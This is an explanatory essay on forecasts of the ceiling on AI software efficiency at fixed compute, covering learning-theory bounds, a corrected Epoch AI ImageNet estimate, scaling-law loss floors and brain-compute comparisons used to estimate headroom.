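# Estimates of the Ceiling on AI Software Efficiency for a Fixed Amount of Compute

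## What it means for software efficiency to have a ceiling

Artificial intelligence improves partly because developers use more computing hardware (compute) and partly because they find better ways of using it (software). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count as software every source of AI progress other than additional compute: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and techniques that let a finished model work on a problem for longer. The ceiling on software efficiency is the limit on how much AI could improve through software alone if the amount of compute stayed fixed.

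Forecasters assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, and their estimates of the distance to it range from about a factor of 10 to a factor of 10^17. The spread matters most to people who study a software-only intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, and each improvement speeds up that work, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. The distance to the ceiling determines how much efficiency can improve before the acceleration has to stop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress must eventually hit computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those are.

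### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, so a run of 1e27 FLOP uses 10^27 operations, or a one followed by 27 zeros. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

Software efficiency is how much a unit of physical compute achieves, given the algorithms, data and methods in use. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, where efficiency is set to one for a stated baseline year or system.

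Suppose a company trains a model with 1e27 FLOP, and over the next year its researchers make training ten times as efficient. The company can now train an equally good model with 1e26 FLOP. Or it can use 1e27 FLOP again, on the same chips, and get a model that would have needed 1e28 FLOP with last year's methods. Relative to those methods, the new run has an effective compute of 1e28 FLOP.

The gain in this example is in training efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. The paper also reports a measured example, in which the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

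Runtime efficiency is how little compute it takes to run a trained system. It tends to rise along with training efficiency, though often more slowly. If an improvement lets a model a quarter of the size perform as well as the old one, running the new model takes a quarter of the compute. Training it takes about a sixteenth, because each piece of data takes a quarter of the compute and, by the scaling rules that DeepMind published in 2022, the smaller model needs only a quarter of the data. Other improvements make training and running more efficient by similar factors. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a two- to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency.

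In an intelligence explosion, runtime efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run at once, while training efficiency affects how capable each one can be. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" only for runtime efficiency, measuring it as the number of human researchers the chips can do the work of. Tadepalli tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do at all separately, because more researchers do not always make up for less ability, and finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than one leading scientist. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability. "Effective compute" can therefore mean different things in different papers. The ceiling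 estimates by Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation, are mainly about training efficiency.

### Why some ceiling must exist

Davidson and Houlden call the ceiling the "effective limits" of software. Their example is a basic calculator, which could never match a top human expert however good its program. Most people will find this claim intuitive, and an argument that computer scientists developed in 1995 for other purposes also supports it.

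In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian sought a definition of rational behaviour that a real machine could satisfy. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best move, but a real machine may not have time to find it. They therefore proposed looking for the best program instead of the best move. For a fixed machine M, set of environments E and scoring method, V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program l. The "bounded-optimal" program is the l with the highest V among all the programs that M can run.

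Such a program has to exist because the number of possible programs is finite. Their example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of those programs play legal chess, but every one has some expected score under tournament conditions, so at least one must have the highest. Russell makes the same argument in conversation in *Defining Intelligence*, saying that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equals, does better than the rest.

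A data centre is a much larger machine, but it is still finite. For a given set of chips, time limit, task and scoring method, some program does best, and no improvement in software can beat it.

The argument shows that a best chess program exists for that old PC, but not how good it is. It would hold whether the program was barely better than those sold in 1995 or could easily beat every grandmaster. Russell and Subramanian don't identify the program, and turn instead to a problem small enough to solve, a mail-sorting machine that chooses among decision rules with known running times and quality. If the deadline is fixed, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. Three of the rules in their paper have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. A six-second deadline puts the ceiling at 0.5, and a machine twice as fast would raise it to 0.7.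 The calculation is easy because it starts from a full list of rules and their quality, and AI researchers have no such list for AI software.

The ceilings on a few components are known. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. If kernel efficiency is 50%, better kernels can at most double it. They also show how one component can limit overall efficiency when the total compute is the sum of what two necessary processes use. If each uses half, cutting one process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency.

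The existence argument also ties each ceiling to one task and one score, and changing either may change which program is best. On a narrow and fully known task, the best program might simply store the answers, and Davidson and Houlden note that AI could in the limit hard-code knowledge instead of learning it. A single figure for "the" ceiling on AI software therefore depends on someone's choice of what the software has to be good at, and that choice is seldom explicit in published estimates.

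### Speed and hardware are separate matters

A ceiling on software efficiency limits the level it can reach, which is different from a limit on how fast it can rise. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the two limits separately in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They think the theoretical maximum speed is around 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so, because developers could implement and test some software improvements within a day. Efficiency could reach a low ceiling within weeks or rise slowly towards a high one for decades. But a higher ceiling also allows a higher top speed, because accelerating progress has more time to accelerate.

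In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares how a ceiling and a cap on the growth rate would shape the curve of progress. A ceiling makes the curve level off. A cap on the amount gained per year makes it a sloping straight line, and a cap on the percentage gained per year makes it an exponential, which is still very fast growth. Ord thinks a cap on the growth rate is particularly likely because each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

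Effective compute is the product of physical compute and software efficiency, so better chips raise it just as better software does. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures software, chip technology and chip production on one scale, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. It bases its limit for chip technology on Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3e20 erasures per joule. At ten erasures per FLOP, that is 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs above the roughly 1e13 of present chips. A developer whose chips are fixed can't make any of these gains. Nearly half of the essay's combined total of 24 OOMs or more comes from hardware, so that total is not a limit on software.

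Shortages of power and buildings can also limit AI long before physical laws do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "physical headroom" as the ratio of the compute that available infrastructure can support to the compute that a given capability requires. In its illustration, a value of 8 at the point where software would reach human-level AI means there is ample infrastructure. A value of 0.75 means there is too little, which delays both human-level AI and later progress. Better algorithms ease the shortage by lowering the compute required. The shortage limits what people can deploy, but it doesn't determine how good the software could be.

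### Ord's list of ceilings

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might level off:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- The limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With the best algorithms and the best hardware, the Solar System still has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
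- The limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- The limits of training data, which is thin in many domains, especially where knowledge is hard to put into words.
- Earlier limits, where the ascent stalls because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

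When the chips are fixed, the entries on resources and hardware no longer apply to the software question, and the algorithmic entry matters most. Neural networks are only some of the programs a machine can run, so the ceiling for neural networks cannot be higher than the ceiling for all programs, and it may be much lower. Estimates differ in which of these two ceilings they describe. Progress might stop below either one because of data shortages or early stalls.

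An intelligence explosion might level off well below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions might level off at different points. Ord complains that people often assume an explosion would reach those limits, and then picture the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational.

### Upwards and downwards

The company in the earlier example could hold performance fixed and spend less, or hold spending fixed and get better performance. Davidson and Houlden apply the same distinction to the ceiling. The downward limit is how far the compute needed for a given capability can fall. The upward limit is how much capability a fixed amount of compute can yield, expressed as the compute the old methods would have needed to reach that capability.

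The compute an improvement saves going downwards from a run and the compute it gains going upwards can differ in OOMs, because an improvement need not multiply efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a function f(C) such that the new algorithm matches the old one's performance at compute C while using only C/f(C). Suppose f is 10 at 1e27 FLOP and 100 at 1e29 FLOP. Going downwards from a 1e27 run, the new algorithm needs 1e26, a saving of 1 OOM. Going upwards, the new algorithm with 1e27 FLOP matches the old one with 1e29, a gain of 2 OOMs. Chan and colleagues give the real example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute.

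Davidson and Houlden think the downward limit could be much nearer, because training compute can't be cut below some minimum. They say nobody could train human-level AI with the computation of one forward pass of GPT-4, which is about what that model uses to produce a single fragment of a word. A cut of ten OOMs from 1e27 FLOP, for example, would leave 1e17 FLOP for the whole training run. They estimate that the human brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second, so the run would use only as much computation as a brain does in 100 seconds.

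Ten OOMs upwards meets no such obvious floor. It means that a 1e27 FLOP run with new methods would do as well as a 1e37 FLOP run with the old ones, but nobody can carry out a 1e37 FLOP run to see how well that is. The figure is meaningful only if present scaling trends continue far beyond anything tested. A downward gain is much easier to check, by training the old and new systems to the same score and counting the FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures past progress in both directions. Its upward result is a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on a capability scale at a fixed training budget, which still has to be converted into compute.

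Davidson and Houlden say the orders of magnitude they estimate beyond the human brain are upward limits. But they add these to the gap between AI training and human learning, which is a downward comparison because it measures the difference in compute needed to reach the same level of ability. The sum is valid only if efficiency gains carry over from one scale to another, so the total is less exact than it looks.

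### Headroom from where?

Headroom is the distance from a starting point to the ceiling, so it depends on where you start. In their main simulation, Davidson and Houlden start from ASARA, their term for AI that can fully automate AI research, and assume 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom. In a variant that starts earlier, with less advanced software, they assume 9 to 19 OOMs. The ceiling is the same in both, and the extra 3 OOMs are the progress they expect before ASARA arrives.

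Headroom also depends on the date from which it is measured. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so a headroom figure for that task dated 2019 would be nearly 3 orders of magnitude larger than one dated 2026, even with the same ceiling.

Headroom also depends on the assumed size of the first training run, because a less efficient starting point leaves more room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, while the earlier essay on physical limits starts from an imagined GPT-6 trained with 1e29. If the two systems are equally able, the imagined GPT-6 has one more OOM of headroom because it took ten times as much compute to train. A large headroom estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that an author believes the ceiling is high.

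Even when the date, system and compute are specified, the size of the ceiling depends on which AI method is used as the scale. Suppose a new kind of AI gained as much capability from a doubling of compute as current AI gains from a thousandfold increase. Four doublings of its efficiency would be a little over 1 OOM on its own scale, but 12 OOMs on the current one. Davidson and Houlden leave such a paradigm shift out of their model and give their figures on the current scale.

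## Bounds from mathematics and learning theory

Russell and Subramanian's argument doesn't give a value for the ceiling. Finding one requires a lower bound, which is a proven minimum number of operations that any program needs to do the task. If an existing program already comes close to the lower bound, no other program can do the task much more efficiently.

### Sorting and other textbook problems

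Sorting is the standard example. Suppose a program has to put n numbers in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The numbers could have arrived in any of n! orders (n! is n × (n−1) × ... × 1), and the program has to find out which. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and the program needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million numbers, that is about 18.5 million. Mergesort, a method from the 1940s that sorts small chunks and then merges them, needs at most about 19 million, so no other method that sorts by comparisons can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5%, or 0.01 OOMs.

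Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, searched the literature for lower bounds on 113 textbook problems. For 64% of them, the best known algorithm matches a lower bound. For another 15%, the gap between the two grows more slowly than the size of the input.

These percentages overstate how little room for improvement remains. Liu compares only how running time grows with the size of the input, so an algorithm that takes 10,000n steps counts as equal to one that takes 10n, even though the second is 3 OOMs faster. About 15% of the bounds depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The thesis calls more than half of the bounds trivial, usually because they reflect only the time needed to read the input. Sometimes a known algorithm takes little longer than that, so the bound is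 close to the true minimum. In other cases, nobody had proved a stronger bound.

The survey also covers only exact solutions in the worst case. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect that further gains will have to come from techniques such as approximation and parallel computing. Approximation is more relevant when compute is fixed, because parallel computing mostly saves time without reducing the number of operations.

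Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, was one of the problems with only a trivial bound in 2021. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the minimum is exactly 9/4. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes the result as settling a central mystery of the field.

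OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound for each size of matrix. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, against a trillion for the schoolbook method, so faster exact multiplication of such matrices could save at most 3.3 OOMs of multiplications. The practical saving is likely to be far smaller, since methods with low exponents tend to have large overheads, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. Like the ceiling on kernels, this ceiling applies to only one component, and an AI system that needed smaller matrices, or none, could get around it.

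### Why learning has so few bounds

The sorting proof is short because it assumes the program can only compare items. A ceiling on AI software has to cover every program a machine can run, which makes it much harder to prove. One example is the task of deciding whether a list contains any repeats. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, every earlier lower bound on the size of logic circuits for problems of this kind was linear, meaning a constant multiple of the input size. The matrix multiplication paper contained the first proof that a circuit needs more than that. The improvement is a factor of (log n)^η, but the proof shows only that η is above zero (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

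AI may now make such bounds less rare. Aaronson had not expected a proof that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. The same day, OpenAI also determined how the number of operations needed for the Fourier transform, a basic tool in signal processing, grows with the input size N. The standard method, which dates from the 1960s, takes about N log N operations, but the true figure turned out to be about N times the square root of log N. So the standard method was not at the ceiling, despite sixty years without progress.

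Better proof techniques won't be enough to prove lower bounds for learning, because a lower bound needs an exact statement of the problem. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2022), which collected the problems that Liu used, points out that benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or answers that can be verified as optimal. The task "do good AI research" is much vaguer than any benchmark. A bound on training compute would also have to limit how much knowledge the programmer may hard-code. Even for well-defined problems close to reasoning, the bounds are weak. Liu's list includes Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning under uncertainty, for which the only bound is that the program must read the input.

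### Epoch AI's ImageNet calculation

The research organisation Epoch AI has nevertheless tried to get a number out of learning theory. *GATE* (2025), the documentation for its economic model of AI automation, estimates the least compute that could train a system on ImageNet, a benchmark in which the system has to assign photographs to about 1,000 classes. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Parameters.** Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model needs about n × d parameters to fit n points in d dimensions smoothly. Epoch AI sets n to 1,000, the number of classes. It sets d to 40, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. That gives 40,000 parameters.
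2. **Data.** A typical image of 500 by 500 pixels contains about 4,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms could get by with 400, and multiplies by 1,000 again to get 400,000 datapoints.
3. **Compute.** Ordinary training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per datapoint, so the total is 6 × 40,000 × 400,000, or about 1e11 FLOP.
4. **Comparison.** ViT-Huge/14, an image model that gets 89% of ImageNet right, took 4e21 FLOP to train. The ratio is about 4e10, which Epoch AI describes as around 10 OOMs (10.6 to be more precise).

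The first step is mistaken because n in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is the number of training examples, and the theorem doesn't depend on the number of classes. By using 1,000 in both places, Epoch AI in effect calculates what it would take to learn ImageNet from one photograph per class.

The benchmark's standard training set has about 1.28 million images. With that value of n, the model needs 51 million parameters and 512 million datapoints, and the compute comes to 1.6e17 FLOP. The headroom falls from 10.6 OOMs to 4.4. The correction is this large because compute scales with the square of n, so a value of n that is 1,280 times too small makes the compute estimate about 1.6 million times too small.

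Bubeck and Sellke made their own estimate for ImageNet, in a passage they call highly speculative. They use the full collection of 14 million images and arrive at 1e10 to 1e11 parameters, which implies roughly 700 to 7,000 dimensions. They knew of the estimate of 40 dimensions but weren't sure it suited their theorem. Putting these figures through the rest of Epoch AI's calculation gives very different answers:

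| Training images (n) | Dimensions (d) | Parameters | "Minimum" FLOP | Headroom in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4e4 | 1e11 | 10.6 |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 5e7 | 1.6e17 | 4.4 |
| 14 million | 40 | 6e8 | 1.9e19 | 2.3 |
| 14 million | about 700 | 1e10 | 3.4e20 | 1.1 |
| 14 million | about 7,000 | 1e11 | 3.4e21 | 0.1 |

All five rows include the assumed cut from 4,000 patches to 400. Without it, each headroom figure drops by 1 OOM and the last one goes below zero, which would put the supposed minimum above what ViT-Huge/14 used.

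### Smooth fitting is not the same as learning

A true minimum can't be higher than what somebody has already achieved, so something is wrong beyond the choice of n. The theorem is about how steep a function has to be if it fits noisy data closely. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p parameters, Bubeck and Sellke show that, up to logarithmic factors,

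L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

where σ² is the noise in the labels and ε is how far the model's training error is below that noise. A model with only n parameters can still fit the data, but its steepness has to grow like √d. Keeping L at a fixed moderate value takes about nd parameters.

The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. The chance that any one such function matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so for one of them to match the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L². The proof makes assumptions about the data that later papers have relaxed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers more kinds of input data, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several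 outputs and examples that depend on one another. Both papers still define n as the number of examples.

A model can learn to classify photographs without meeting the theorem's conditions. It doesn't have to fit its training data more closely than the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke say that stopping training early could avoid the need for a large model. It also doesn't have to be smooth. Smoothness mainly protects against tiny changes to an image that fool the system. The parameter count is rough even for smooth models. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. In the experiments they use for comparison, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters.

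A model can also meet the condition without learning anything useful. Bubeck and Sellke give a formula that fits idealised data smoothly by placing a small bump at each training example, with the example's label as its height. Its n(d+1) parameters are copied straight from the data. For 1.28 million images in 40 dimensions, copying these roughly 52 million numbers takes some 9 OOMs less work than the 1.6e17 FLOP in the corrected calculation. The resulting function would fit every training image but output zero for almost any new one.

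The step from parameters to compute has the same weakness. Ordinary training uses six FLOP per parameter per datapoint, but nobody has proved that training can't use fewer. The 4.4 OOMs are what Epoch AI's method gives once n has its proper meaning, but they are not a better estimate of the real headroom, because the method gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the compute needed for learning. *GATE* itself calls the ceiling "highly speculative" and, after considering two other rough arguments, uses a default far below 10 OOMs.

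### The floor on prediction error

Scaling laws for language models contain something that looks more like a limit. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. The error, or loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that actually came next. The 2022 DeepMind formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

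where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms add up to about 0.25, for a loss of 1.94. More parameters and data shrink those terms towards zero, but the 1.69 stays. Researchers call it the irreducible loss. It is there because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect reader can't be certain which word a writer will choose next.

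A floor on error does not set a ceiling on efficiency, because it does not determine how much compute is needed to approach that floor. The best possible prediction for tosses of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half. The error floor is therefore high, and a one-line program reaches it with almost no compute. A long stream of digits that a cipher has generated from a short key is almost perfectly predictable in principle, so its error floor is close to zero, but a predictor without the key might need an astronomical amount of compute to get there.

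Likewise, if a new algorithm made language model training a thousand times more compute-efficient, the irreducible loss would stay at 1.69 and developers would get close to it sooner. The formula would be just as consistent with a millionfold gain.

The floor does make large gains hard to see in the loss. If N and D grow in the best proportion, 10 OOMs more effective compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor about 34-fold. In the example, the loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.70, and 7 more OOMs would lower it by less than 0.01. Those 7 OOMs could still be valuable, because most text is easy to continue, and a model that learned to predict the key step of a difficult proof would barely lower its average loss. But a forecaster can't infer their value from the loss. The 1.69 floor is also an extrapolation, for one body of text, from runs whose losses stayed well above it.

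### Does complexity theory keep AI near human level?

Some writers have argued from the mathematics of hard problems that the ceiling is close to human ability. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a version of this argument by Ramez Naam, who starts from the fact that the work needed to solve many problems grows much faster than their size. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is only 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Repeating the step gives 1.19 and then 1.09, so each generation is closer to the level of the original team.

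This model can't be right as it stands, since the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. But Naam has a more careful version, in which each further unit of intelligence is harder to gain than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI* accepts that progress might then converge on a finite limit if the amount of computation were fixed, but replies that a capable AI would acquire more. Neither that reply nor the essay's points about specialised chips apply to the ceiling on software, which is defined for fixed compute. Running more copies helps only as far as better software reduces the compute each copy needs.

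Naam's worry is justified for some problems. A program that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps. Making it 10 OOMs more efficient lets it handle only 33 more choices in the same time. If intelligence depended on solving such problems, even a very high ceiling on efficiency would make little difference.

Most useful work doesn't seem to face such steep costs, though, because they usually apply to exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a well-known hard problem, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities and have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two minds facing the same growth in difficulty can still differ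 by orders of magnitude in what they get done.

Small advantages can also add up. Chess is hard in the complexity-theoretic sense, but computers still play it far better than people. The essay compares the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games and, if no games were drawn, would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

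The essay also quotes Aaronson's argument that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, an AI would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve every hard problem. Nothing in complexity theory suggests that our rules of thumb are the best possible.

I find these replies convincing against a ceiling at human level, but they leave open where above it the ceiling is.

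## Comparing AI training with a human lifetime of learning

Nobody can calculate the ceiling, so forecasters compare AI with an existing learner that is much more efficient, usually the human brain. If a person can become a good AI researcher with far less computation than an AI system needs, then AI software has at least that much room to improve. This assumes that FLOP are a fair measure of what the brain does and that chips could run something similar.

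Most of these forecasters assume that the brain does about 1e15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is 9.5e8 seconds, which they round to 1e9, so they estimate lifetime learning compute at 1e24 FLOP. Changing the learning time has little effect on this estimate, since either excluding sleep or stopping at age 20 would lower it by less than 0.2 OOMs. The assumed speed of the brain matters much more, because plausible values span at least 4 OOMs.

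### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do. Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

An amount of compute that is enough for a task may be more than the minimum needed. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

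Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to represent the effect of each arrival, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires gives the same range, with 1e11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second each.

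This estimate leaves out two things that could increase the compute required. The first is learning, the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. Carlsmith thinks various models of learning would fit within the same range, partly because some of the processes are slow, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. Learning matters a lot for the lifetime calculation, because a simulated newborn that could think but not learn would never become an expert. The second is signalling that doesn't use ordinary spikes, such as signalling by glia, non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons. If modelling each glial cell took as much compute as modelling a neuron, the total would be less than twice as large.

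His other methods are rougher:

- **Scaling up from a known function.** An efficient image classifier uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes 1e10 FLOP per second. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 1e15 to 1e16 for the whole brain. He describes these inputs as "very made-up". Neural networks that imitate the retina give much higher figures, from 1e16 to 1e20.
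- **Energy.** The brain runs on about 20 watts. By Landauer's limit, that pays for at most 7e21 bit erasures per second at body temperature. This isn't a strict cap on the FLOP required, since a useful operation in the brain need not erase a bit, but several experts told Carlsmith that the requirement was probably far lower.
- **Communication.** Comparing how fast brains and computers move information gives 1e14 or less in one version and 1e16 to 3e17 in another. Carlsmith hadn't checked either in detail.

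He concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Forecasters who multiply the 1e15 figure by thirty years are therefore using one person's estimate of what is probably enough. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17, and says there is no canonical answer.

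Other papers get different totals from much the same inputs. *More than MACs* (2025) combines 0.7 spikes per second with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which implies 7e13 to 7e14 synaptic operations per second, though it calls equating a synapse with a multiplication "reductive". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP per second, far above Carlsmith's best guess. But it assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the fastest rate their recovery time allows. At one spike per second, its formula would give about 1e14 to 1e15.

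The widest range is in a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives that range as 1e15 to 1e30. The roadmap estimated what it would take to emulate a brain, which may require much more biological detail than matching the brain's abilities.

### Four gaps and one lifetime

Davidson and Houlden divide the 1e28 FLOP they assume for training ASARA by 1e24 and get 4 OOMs, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6. Davidson and colleagues get 5 OOMs in their February 2025 essay, using a hypothetical GPT-6. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, or 5 OOMs. Epoch AI's documentation for *GATE* follows a 2023 report by Davidson and gets about 12 OOMs.

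| Source | AI training run (FLOP) | Human lifetime (FLOP) | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 1e28, for ASARA | 1e24 | 4 (range 2 to 6) |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1e29, for an imagined GPT-6 | 1e24 | 5 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1e29, for an imagined GPT-6 | 1e24 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, after Davidson (2023) | 1e36, for AI that can do every task | 1e24 | 12 |

All four estimates use the same figure for human lifetime learning, 1e24 FLOP, so they range from 4 to 12 OOMs only because they assume different training runs. If that figure is wrong, all four are wrong by the same factor. The estimates also aren't independent, since Davidson contributed to three of them and MacAskill to two.

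The 1e36 figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, who used the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. It is 20 billion times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run at the start of 2025. *GATE* measures the 1e36 in effective compute, so better software would supply part of it, and nobody would carry out a physical run that large. But the 1e28 for ASARA is physical compute, used with whatever methods exist when ASARA arrives.

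Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the estimates assume software from different dates. Davidson and Houlden expect about 3 OOMs of software progress before ASARA. Without that progress, their 1e28 run would have to be a 1e31 run, which is still 5 OOMs short of 1e36. Those 5 OOMs reflect a real disagreement about how hard human-level AI is to train, and are unrelated to the brain's efficiency. The 1e36 figure looks doubtful to anyone who expects full automation of AI research within a few years, because software progress alone would take 20 years to turn a 1e36 run into a 1e28 run at the 0.4 OOMs per year that Epoch AI cites for language models.

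### How large are actual training runs?

The training runs in the smaller estimates are also hypothetical. Forethought's figure for GPT-6 assumes that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. MacAskill and Moorhouse give 1.9e21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1e25 for GPT-4, a ratio of about 11,000. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by that ratio gives 2.3e29 FLOP, or roughly 1e29.

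OpenAI has since released a real GPT-6, and the industry trend suggests its training run was much smaller than the 1e28 FLOP assumed for ASARA. Epoch AI put the largest run at 5e25 FLOP at the start of 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse report growth of about 4.5 times per year since 2010, which would make the largest runs about 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. They also cite a 90% interval for recent growth of 1.5 to 11.8 times per year, which would give a range of 1e26 to 7e27. This is an extrapolation and not a measurement of GPT-6, but even the top of the range is below 1e28. At 4.5 times per year, the largest run would reach 1e28 in mid-2028 and 1e29 around the start of 2030.

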